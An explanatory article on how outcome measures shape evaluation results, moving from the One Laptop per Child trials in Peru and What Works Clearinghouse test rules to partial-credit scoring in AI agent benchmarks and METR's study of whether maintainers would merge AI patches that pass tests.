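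INTRAC's *Outcomes Outputs and Impact* (2024) describes "great inconsistency" in how organisations interpret the terms "output", "outcome" and "impact". The OECD counts new skills as outputs, so one training programme could report its final quiz scores as an output while another called them an outcome. The word "results" covers outputs, outcomes and impacts, so an agency can truthfully announce results when it has only delivered goods. The term "impact evaluation" can also mislead, because some people use it for any study that estimates what would have happened without the programme, including one that measures only outputs.

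### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in 2005, aimed to supply cheap, durable laptops to children in poor regions. Peru bought about 902,000 of them, more than any other country. The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but no internet access.

Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, reported a randomised trial of a programme that supplied computers to rural primary schools. The trial covered 318 schools. After 15 months, the programme had raised the number of computers per student nearly tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more both at school and at home. The trial found no evidence of an effect on maths or language scores, which an evaluation that counted only computers would have missed. A 2012 version of the paper also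 found no effect on enrolment, although it reported some gains in general cognitive skills.

Fifteen months may be too soon to judge, because teachers need time to learn how to use new equipment. Lakdawala and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of internet access on test scores in Peruvian schools grew several-fold between the first year and the fifth. The effect of the laptops might also have grown with time.

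*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a different sample of 531 schools. The government had randomly assigned 296 of them to receive laptops from 2009. The researchers used official records to follow the schools and their pupils up to 2019, and surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013.

They measured differences in test scores in *standard deviations* (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.4 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile.

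| Measure | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Laptops per student, end of 2009 | About 1, against almost none in control schools |
| Teachers who reported training on the laptops | Up 35 percentage points, from 28% |
| Pupils who had used such a laptop at home the day before | Up 20 percentage points |
| Pupils' skill with the programme's laptop | Up 0.41 SD |
| Pupils' skill with an ordinary PC | Up 0.17 SD, marginally significant |
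| Pupils' internet skills | No significant effect |
| Computer use in class | Up 0.8 hours a week from 3.7, not significant |
| Maths and reading scores in second grade | No significant effect |
| Pupils moving up a grade each year | Down 1.0 percentage point, from 86.9% |
| University enrolment | No significant effect |

Combining the second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016, the researchers could rule out gains larger than 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading with 95% confidence, so noisy data alone don't explain the missing effect on test scores. Two features of the trial limit what it can show. Control schools began receiving some laptops in 2011 and had 0.4 per student by 2019, so the later comparisons are between full and partial provision. Second-graders had been in the programme for only two years when they took the exam, though pupils tested in eighth grade showed no significant gains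 either.

The survey suggests at what point the programme stopped having its intended effects. More teachers received training, but their digital skills did not measurably improve, and they used computers in lessons only slightly more than teachers in control schools. Pupils used the laptops significantly more for entertainment, while the increase in academic use was smaller and not statistically significant. Cueto and colleagues conclude that schools needed more help with teaching. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it because it did not assign schools different amounts of help.

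The results for finishing school are less clear. Pupils in laptop schools were less likely to finish on time, by 2.2 percentage points for primary school and 3.1 points for secondary school. Neither difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, and the programme had no effect on whether pupils eventually finished primary school. The 2024 abstract nevertheless reported lower on-time completion. The abstract of the later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), reports no significant effects on completion, which is the safer summary of the evidence.

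### Proximal and distal outcomes

Education researchers call an outcome *proximal* if it is close to what a programme taught and *distal* if it is further away. In Peru, the gains in digital skills shrank as the tests became more distal. They were largest on the laptop pupils had been given, smaller on an ordinary PC and undetectable on the internet. In a separate trial in Lima, described in *One Laptop per Child at Home*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015) gave about 1,000 laptops to primary pupils to use at home. Those pupils scored about 0.8 SD higher on a test of using the laptop, but their teachers reported that they put less effort into schoolwork.

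A programme can have a much larger effect on a test of what it taught than on a general test, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Tes' *The EEF view* gives the example of a vocabulary programme, which will probably show a big effect if researchers test pupils on the words it taught. Suppose the programme teaches 100 words and raises the average number that pupils know from 30 to 70. Their average score on a test of those words rises by 40 percentage points. If a general test draws its questions from 2,000 words, including those 100, and pupils learn none of the others, their average score rises by 40/2,000, or 2 percentage points.

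Researchers usually report such gains as an *effect size*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation:

effect size = (average with programme − average without programme) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points on both tests, learning the same 40 words gives an effect size of 2.0 on the test of taught words and 0.1 on the general test.

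Under a common rule of thumb proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. By that standard, the programme's effect is either very large or negligible. Kraft (2020) objects to using these thresholds in education because Cohen based them on a few small laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Field trials in schools often produce effects that are small by Cohen's standards, or none at all. An effect size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

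### How much the choice of test matters

Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, examined 645 evaluations of reading, maths and science programmes. Effect sizes were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. These features may well occur together, since a team running a small first trial of its own programme might also write its own test. A simple comparison of the two kinds of test therefore does not show how much of the gap comes from the test itself.

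Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin later tried to separate the causes by analysing 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies, according to a summary by EdCentral. They distinguished between broad independent tests of a subject, narrow independent tests of particular skills, and tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme. Tests made by interested parties still showed larger effects after the analysis accounted for study quality and programme type.

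*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* looked at pupils' answers to individual questions, using 45 effect sizes from 30 studies. Effects were larger on tests where the programme helped much more with some questions than with others, and also on tests where the gains were less concentrated on easy questions. Accounting for these two patterns reduced the gap between researcher-made and independent tests from 0.24 SD to 0.15 SD, leaving more than half of it unexplained. The reduction fits the vocabulary example, in which pupils gain a great deal on questions about taught words and nothing on the rest.

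A gap of 0.24 SD is several times the largest effect on maths or reading that the long-run laptop trial could not rule out. A programme with no effect on general achievement could therefore look worthwhile solely because of the test used to evaluate it.

### The rule against over-aligned tests

The What Works Clearinghouse, part of the US Department of Education, reviews studies of education programmes and rates the evidence. Its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022) sets four standards for an outcome measure. The measure must appear to test what it is meant to test, give reasonably consistent scores, and use data collected in the same way from the programme and comparison groups. It must also not be *over-aligned* with the programme, which would give one group an unfair advantage. For example, a reading test is likely to be over-aligned if it uses passages or vocabulary that only the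 programme's pupils have studied.

The rule has an exception for material that pupils can learn only by being taught it. A programme that teaches the alphabet, for example, may test pupils on it. The exception doesn't cover reading comprehension, because pupils can improve at it without studying any particular set of passages.

Many cases fall between these examples. If one class studies electricity while another studies plants, a test on electricity favours the first class, but electricity is also a normal part of school science. The review team's leaders decide such cases, and two teams could reasonably disagree. Subject experts can advise the leaders on whether the content is "broadly educationally relevant".

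When a reviewer finds an over-aligned measure, the result based on it fails the standards. The review continues if the study has another eligible measure that passes all four. Otherwise, the study receives the rating "Does Not Meet WWC Standards" and the review stops, even if the researchers assigned pupils to groups carefully.

The What Works Clearinghouse also considers who made the test. It calls a measure non-independent if the programme's developers created it, or if the study's authors created it and it is not in wider use. Under the clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025), results from non-independent measures in maths, broad achievement and most areas of literacy can only be "supplemental" findings. The clearinghouse rates a programme's effectiveness from main findings alone, so a programme cannot get a good rating based on its developer's own reading test. The rule does not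 cover science or technology, where a researcher-made test can still provide the main finding if it meets the other standards.

These rules favour broad tests but do not generally favour lasting effects. For most outcomes, the main finding is the one measured closest to the end of the programme, and no more than a year after it. Later results are supplemental. The exceptions are earnings, employment, college degrees and professional credentials, which researchers must normally measure at least a year after the programme ends. A reading programme whose benefits disappear after two years could therefore keep a favourable rating, although readers could find the later results among the supplemental findings.

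### The case for proximal tests

A teacher who has taught 100 words might reasonably object to being judged on 1,900 others. More distal outcomes depend more on things the programme does not control, such as pupils' home lives and what other teachers do. The OECD similarly describes outputs as within the control of the team that runs a programme. In earlier working definitions, from 2000, it noted that governments usually cannot fully control outcomes.

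This argument is strong on whom to hold responsible but weaker on measurement, because in a randomised trial the other causes affect both groups alike on average and do not bias the comparison. However, distal effects are usually small, which makes them hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 1,570 in each group, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5 SD. Trials that assign whole schools generally need more. A small trial with only a distal test may therefore miss a real benefit.

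Proximal tests also help to identify where a programme failed. In Peru, they showed that pupils had learned to use the laptops, so an inability to use them did not explain the lack of gains in maths and reading.

However, a proximal test is a poor guide for a ministry choosing what to buy, because pupils in each programme are likely to do well on the material it taught them. Teacher magazine's *Effect sizes* recommends evaluating programmes with standardised distal measures, experimental designs and large samples from many schools. It is hard for a short vocabulary course to raise scores on the broad test, but a ministry that wants better readers needs to know whether the course produces them.

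## Partial credit and finished tasks in agent benchmarks

Evaluators of AI agents can score each run both on how much of the task the agent completed and on whether it finished, whereas education researchers need separate tests to measure narrow and broad effects.

### Four scores from one run

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* introduced the KNOWS benchmark in September 2026. In each of the benchmark's 110 tasks, a web agent must find information online and turn it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which would take a person about two hours. The average task has six checkpoints and 25 steps, where a "step" is a requirement that the grader checks, such as a bold heading, not an action by the agent.

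Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and checkpoint j contains Sⱼ steps, of which the agent gets kⱼ right. The table shows the benchmark's four metrics, with scores for one invented run and for Comet, the best system tested. Comet is Perplexity's AI browser, tested with the model Claude Opus 4.7.

| Metric | Calculation for one task | Invented run | Comet, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if kⱼ = Sⱼ for every checkpoint, otherwise 0 | 0% | 2.7% |
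| Average successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ | 50% | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (1/C) Σ kⱼ/Sⱼ | 81% | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | Σ kⱼ / Σ Sⱼ | 65% | 64.7% |

In the invented run, the four checkpoints have 12, 4, 2 and 2 steps, and the agent gets 6, 3, 2 and 2 of them right. The checkpoint fraction is 81% because it weights all checkpoints equally, so each of the two-step checkpoints, which the agent got fully right, counts as much as the 12-step one. The step fraction, which weights all steps equally, is 13 of 20, or 65%.

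Comet finished three of the 110 tasks, and no other system finished any. A press release could truthfully report Comet's result as 3% or 70%, but the higher figure is weak evidence that the work was usable. One of Comet's slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, but its layout was too messy to present. The paper describes such outputs as common but doesn't count them, so we don't know what share of the unfinished files a user could have repaired quickly.

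The success rate also has a weakness, because one grading error can turn a success into a failure. KNOWS's automatic graders agreed with a human expert on 82 of 100 sampled judgments. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, with each error independent of the others, a flawless 25-step run would pass only 60% of the time, although its expected step fraction would be 98%. The researchers confirmed that a human-made solution to each task passes every check, but a different, equally good solution might not.

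### The case for partial credit in OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld tested agents on computer tasks that took a person about two minutes, and scored them pass or fail. The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), such as submitting an expenses claim, take a median of 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab, which led the project, argues that pass/fail is too coarse for tasks this long, because an agent that achieves nothing gets the same score as one that does most of the work but misses a final check. The new version therefore averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. The grader applies them to the state of the computer at the end of the run, in no fixed order, so an agent can take any route that works.

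Evaluators can also check an agent's progress during a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, which helps developers distinguish an agent that mistypes from one that clicks in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark and 83.4% on OSWorld, so a progress score is not always higher than a final-outcome score, possibly because an agent can reach the right end state without meeting every subgoal.

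Although XLANG Lab argued for partial credit, it kept full completion as its primary metric. The first three rows below show its own results. The others come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a leaderboard that collects results from several testers.

| Agent | Tester | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | XLANG Lab | 18.2% | 48.9% |
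| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are practically tied on partial score, but Opus 4.7's completion rate is five percentage points higher. The last three agents rank in opposite orders on the two measures, though their testers used different settings. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 under XLANG Lab's conditions give a cleaner comparison. Letting the model think longer raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but did not increase the number of tasks it completed, which went from ten to nine, a difference that could easily be chance.

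Publishers disagree about whether to emphasize completion rates or partial scores. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it distinguishes between agents better. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported a partial score of 62.6% but no completion rate. Snorkel AI ran the same model and measured a partial score of 62.7% and a completion rate of 27.3%.

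OpenAI also used partial credit to compare its GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra led by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which Fable had used a fallback model. A customer cannot tell from this lead which model finished more assignments.

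High partial credit is also a weak sign that a run succeeded. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* describes three failed runs of one spreadsheet task that, according to the logs, met three, five and nine of its nine requirements. The benchmark's own test rejected the file saved in the run that met all nine. The paper proposes adding the official result as a tenth item, which limits that run to 90%. On a larger set of runs, the log-based score ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

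### How the ranking changes in Bank-World

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, approves payments and revises instructions. Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1, which drops to 0 if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. A full pass means meeting every requirement. Two of the tested models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each graded the same attempts.

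| Model (multi-turn tasks) | Mean reward, Sol judging | Mean reward, Opus judging | Full passes in 200 attempts | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 | 36.5% | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 | 44.0% | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.422 | 36.5% | 22 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 | 42.5% | 14 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

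Every model leads at least one column. Opus has the highest mean reward when Sol judges, but Gemini leads by 0.005 when Opus judges. Opus has the most full passes under both judges. Switching the judge from Sol to Opus raised Gemini's reward by more than Opus's, so the change can't be explained simply by a judge favouring itself. None of the multi-turn differences in reward or full passes is statistically reliable, because 25 tasks are too few to separate models this close together.

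Gemini has a higher mean reward than Sol despite 12 fewer full passes, because 31 of its attempts earned partial credit, compared with three of Sol's. Whether that should count in Gemini's favour depends on how useful a partly finished banking task is. In the single-turn tasks, which involve no simulated employee, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 (30%) of them.

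One of those tasks was to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. All 32 attempts valued the partners' assets correctly and paid out exactly $40,000. Opus and Sol gave each partner the right amount every time, Grok did so once in eight attempts, and Gemini never did. A grader that checked only the valuation or the total would have passed all 32 attempts.

### Success at least once and success every time

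The last two columns of the table depend on how consistent a model is. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

If a model has a 40% chance of passing each task on each independent attempt, then over eight attempts it should pass about 98% of tasks at least once and 0.07% every time. If it instead always passes 40% of tasks and always fails the rest, both figures are 40%. Its average over single attempts is 40% in either case. Grok is closer to the first pattern, since it passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once and none every time. Sol is closer to the second, passing 14 at least once and five every time.

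Researchers usually write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k, two notations that are easy to confuse. They can estimate both from n attempts at a task, for any k up to n. If the model passes c of the n attempts, the estimate of pass@k is the share of k-attempt subsets with at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass^k is the share in which every attempt succeeds, C(c, k)/C(n, k). A model that passes six of eight attempts gets 96% on pass@2 and 54% on pass^2.

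The right measure depends on what happens when an agent fails. If a user can easily recognise a correct answer, as with a computer-checked proof, one success in eight attempts may be enough. It may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But a bank that lets an agent make payments without review needs the agent to succeed every time.

A score that counts only questions answered correctly on every attempt can also be lower than a model's average accuracy on a single attempt. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it answered the other questions correctly.

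### The do-nothing baseline

An agent can earn partial credit for conditions that were met before it started. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on features and bug fixes that require changes in two or more code repositories. Each task has tests that fail at first and should pass once the work is done, and most also have tests that already pass and should keep passing. The 89 tasks used for one experiment had 2,532 tests of the first kind and 18,051 of the second. An agent that changes nothing would therefore pass 18,051 of the 20,583 tests, or 88%, and solve no tasks.

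An agent that does nothing scores 88.7% across all 120 tasks. The middle column below combines the two pass rates that Wang and colleagues report, weighted by the number of tests.

| Agent | All tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 88.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Claude Code | 87.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 87.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol with Codex CLI | 96.9% | 42.5% |

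Opus 5 solved 42 tasks, yet it passed fewer tests overall than an agent that did nothing, because it broke more tests than it fixed. The combined pass rate also puts Opus 5 within half a percentage point of Gemini, which solved fewer than a third as many tasks. Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by making whole-task success their main measure and keeping the two kinds of test apart. An evaluator who still wants a single partial score can subtract the baseline:

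adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This puts doing nothing at 0% and a perfect result at 100%. GPT-5.6-sol gets 73% and Opus 5 gets −10%.

Benchmark designers can also build the baseline into the scoring rules. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, required that an agent making no progress on a PowerPoint task score zero. Some of their checks, such as whether the agent left the other slides alone, are ones that an idle agent passes. They therefore separated the critical requirements from the rest and scored a group containing both kinds as

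score = max{0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average)}

Passing the non-critical checks can prevent a deduction but cannot earn credit. If a task has three critical checks and two non-critical ones that an idle agent passes, doing nothing scores 40% on a simple average and 0% under this rule. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 45% of the tasks with an average score of 57%, while people completed 80% with an average score of 90%.

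Rupawalla checked what reward an agent would receive for doing nothing. Mandatory requirements forced the reward to zero in all 25 single-turn tasks and 20 of the multi-turn ones. In the other five multi-turn tasks, the agent could have received between 0.67 and 0.90 if the judge had passed everything left to its discretion. Rupawalla did not run the judge on those cases, so the real rewards may be much lower.

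### Counting only finished work

The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for partly finished work. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it to measure how much paid work AI agents could do from start to finish. Its 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation, represent over 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's. The headline measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*).

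When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. At that level the measure could barely distinguish between systems. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, lists the older models Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 at 2.08% and 2.50%, a difference of one project. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

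The 2025 scores were too low to show much about which system was ahead, but businesses could correctly conclude from them that agents could do almost none of these projects unaided. The later scores are just as easy to interpret, though some of the increase may come from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety tested the July models with stronger tools than before.

### Can all-or-nothing scoring make progress look sudden?

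An all-or-nothing measure can make steady improvement look abrupt, as the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months does. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about the "emergent" abilities other researchers had reported, which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones.

Suppose an answer is five tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then correct with probability p^5, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Someone who saw only the share of correct answers might conclude that the model suddenly learned the skill between the first and second measurements.

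Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family doing arithmetic. The sudden jumps disappeared when they counted how many tokens in each answer were wrong. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models got a few answers exactly right, too few to show up in a small test. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The team also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a strict enough metric.

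Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", replied in a blog post that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is useless even though one of its digits is right. This is a good reason to report exact answers, but the underlying improvement could still have been gradual.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) challenged the explanation that strict metrics produce sudden improvements. They compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The turning point remained on multiple-choice tests when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so a strict metric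 can't account for every sudden improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued only that the reported cases were probably products of the metric, and did not rule out that real ones exist.

The Remote Labor Index's automation rate cannot show whether AI agents improved gradually at freelance work. If each project had 20 independent requirements, an increase in the success rate on each requirement from 83% to 96% would be enough to raise the automation rate from 2.5% to 41.3%. To find out whether progress was this gradual, evaluators would need to score the requirements separately on the same projects.

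## Code that passes tests and code that is merged

An evaluation that gives no partial credit can still measure an intermediate outcome. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved only if the agent's code passes every test, but in an open-source project the code also needs a maintainer's approval. Developers propose a change, or *patch*, by opening a *pull request*, and a maintainer who accepts the request *merges* the patch.

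### What SWE-bench Verified checks

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. After it submits a patch, an automated grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. As in WideSWE, some of these tests check the fix and others check that existing features still work, and the patch succeeds only if it passes them all. The benchmark is called "Verified" because people screened out issues whose tests would reject valid fixes.

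The grader does not check whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions or breaks something that no test covers. DataNorth AI's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. This does not mean that the model can resolve 95% of such issues to a maintainer's satisfaction, which the benchmark does not test.

### What maintainers decided about the same patches

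METR tested this on older models in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues and decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

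The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had merged years before. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, where these projects manage their code, in private copies of each project restored to its state at the time of the issue.

Two departures from normal practice affected the result. The projects' usual automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Nobody had asked the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to ignore the usual rule that a patch must include them, which favoured the AI patches.

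Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's grader and 31 had failed. METR counted all other failing patches as rejected without having them reviewed. To check that assumption, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. Only one of those issues had a valid patch that the grader had wrongly failed.

On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Adjusting for how strictly the maintainers judged human patches reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). METR led with the adjusted figure.

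### Adjusting for the human baseline

The adjustment is necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged every one of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the rate for human patches:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate for AI patches / merge rate for human patches

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The grader passes all the human patches, so its baseline is 100% and the adjustment doesn't change its scores.

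METR's two gaps are consistent with an average pass rate of about 58% and a raw merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. After adjustment, the AI figure was a little under 60%, which METR summarises by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

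Dividing by 68% treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. It also assumes maintainers reject good AI patches as often as human patches and never accept a bad patch. Suppose instead they accept 10% of bad patches. If a share q of the AI patches is good, the raw merge rate is 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q). A raw rate of 34% then means about 41% of the patches are good, rather than 50%.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from roughly 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate in METR's example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap is still the fairer main figure, because the raw gap measures agents against a standard that a third of the accepted human work did not meet.

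### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR asked for the main reason for each rejection. The categories, from least to most serious, were poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. All three occurred, so style alone does not explain the gap. Some patches passed every test but did not fix the problem.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models in ways that the test scores did not reflect. The number of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the rejected patches worked and failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, although 61 of its patches passed the tests, compared with 63 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

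Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They rated the human patches at 90% on average, which suggests that many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the raw gap between the grader and maintainers narrowed from 34.9 to 23.8 percentage points. Requests for small final changes therefore explain some of the gap but not most of it.

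### Whether the gap is growing

Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this only weak evidence of a growing gap. The estimate depends heavily on which models and projects the analysis includes. A positive number in the last column below means that merge rates improved more slowly than test scores.

| Analysis | Average gap (points) | Difference in yearly improvement (points, with standard error) |
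|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, all five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Raw, all five models | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led the field when released | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |

The average gap is similar in every adjusted analysis, but the trend changes sign for scikit-learn. Based on this study, a forecaster could reasonably discount a test score but should not assume that the discount grows each year.

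METR also cautions that the gap does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after reviewers object, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers a single benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from 2025. The human patches for these issues change only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger pieces of work.

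### Benchmarks that grade for mergeability

Reviews by maintainers are slow, expensive and hard to repeat for every new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build the maintainers' judgment into the grader. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a patch would need for them to merge it.

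Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are *blockers*. The maintainer would refuse a patch that fails a blocker, for example because it gives an incorrect result, performs poorly or changes files that the task did not involve. Failing the other criteria, such as those for readability and style, would not necessarily prevent a merge.

To check these criteria, the grader runs ordinary tests of the code's behaviour. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where meaningful tests should fail. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. One language model judges qualities such as readability, and another adapts the tests when a valid solution uses, for example, a different function name than they expect.

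One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, and the patch scored zero.

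Another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment. The METR reviewers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so opinions about what is mergeable clearly vary. Judging every patch against the same written list removes the variation between reviews but makes one maintainer's preferences the standard. Lu and colleagues tried to limit grading errors by having authors write deliberately bad solutions that might pass and valid alternatives that might fail. They report an 81% reduction compared with SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false passes and in another as a reduction in all grading errors.

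### The rubric score and the pass rate

FrontierCode has two measures. The *pass rate* is the share of solutions that clear every blocker. For the *rubric score*, a solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and one that clears them all gets the weighted share of criteria it meets. This means that

rubric score = pass rate × average score of the solutions that pass

The rubric score can never be higher than the pass rate, unlike the partial-credit score in OSWorld 2.0, which exceeds the completion rate because it counts unfinished work.

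The table gives both measures for models from mid-2026. Diamond contains the hardest 50 tasks, Main the hardest 100, and Extended all 150. The last column is calculated from the formula. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 come from a post by Cognition, and the others come from Agentpedia. Digital Applied (2026) traces the Diamond results to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Tasks | Rubric score | Pass rate | Average score of passing solutions |
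|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Diamond | 29.3% | 30.2% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Diamond | 13.4% | 14.5% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Diamond | 5.7% | 6.4% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Main | 46.3% | 48.8% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Main | 34.3% | 37.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Main | 25.5% | 28.2% | 90% |
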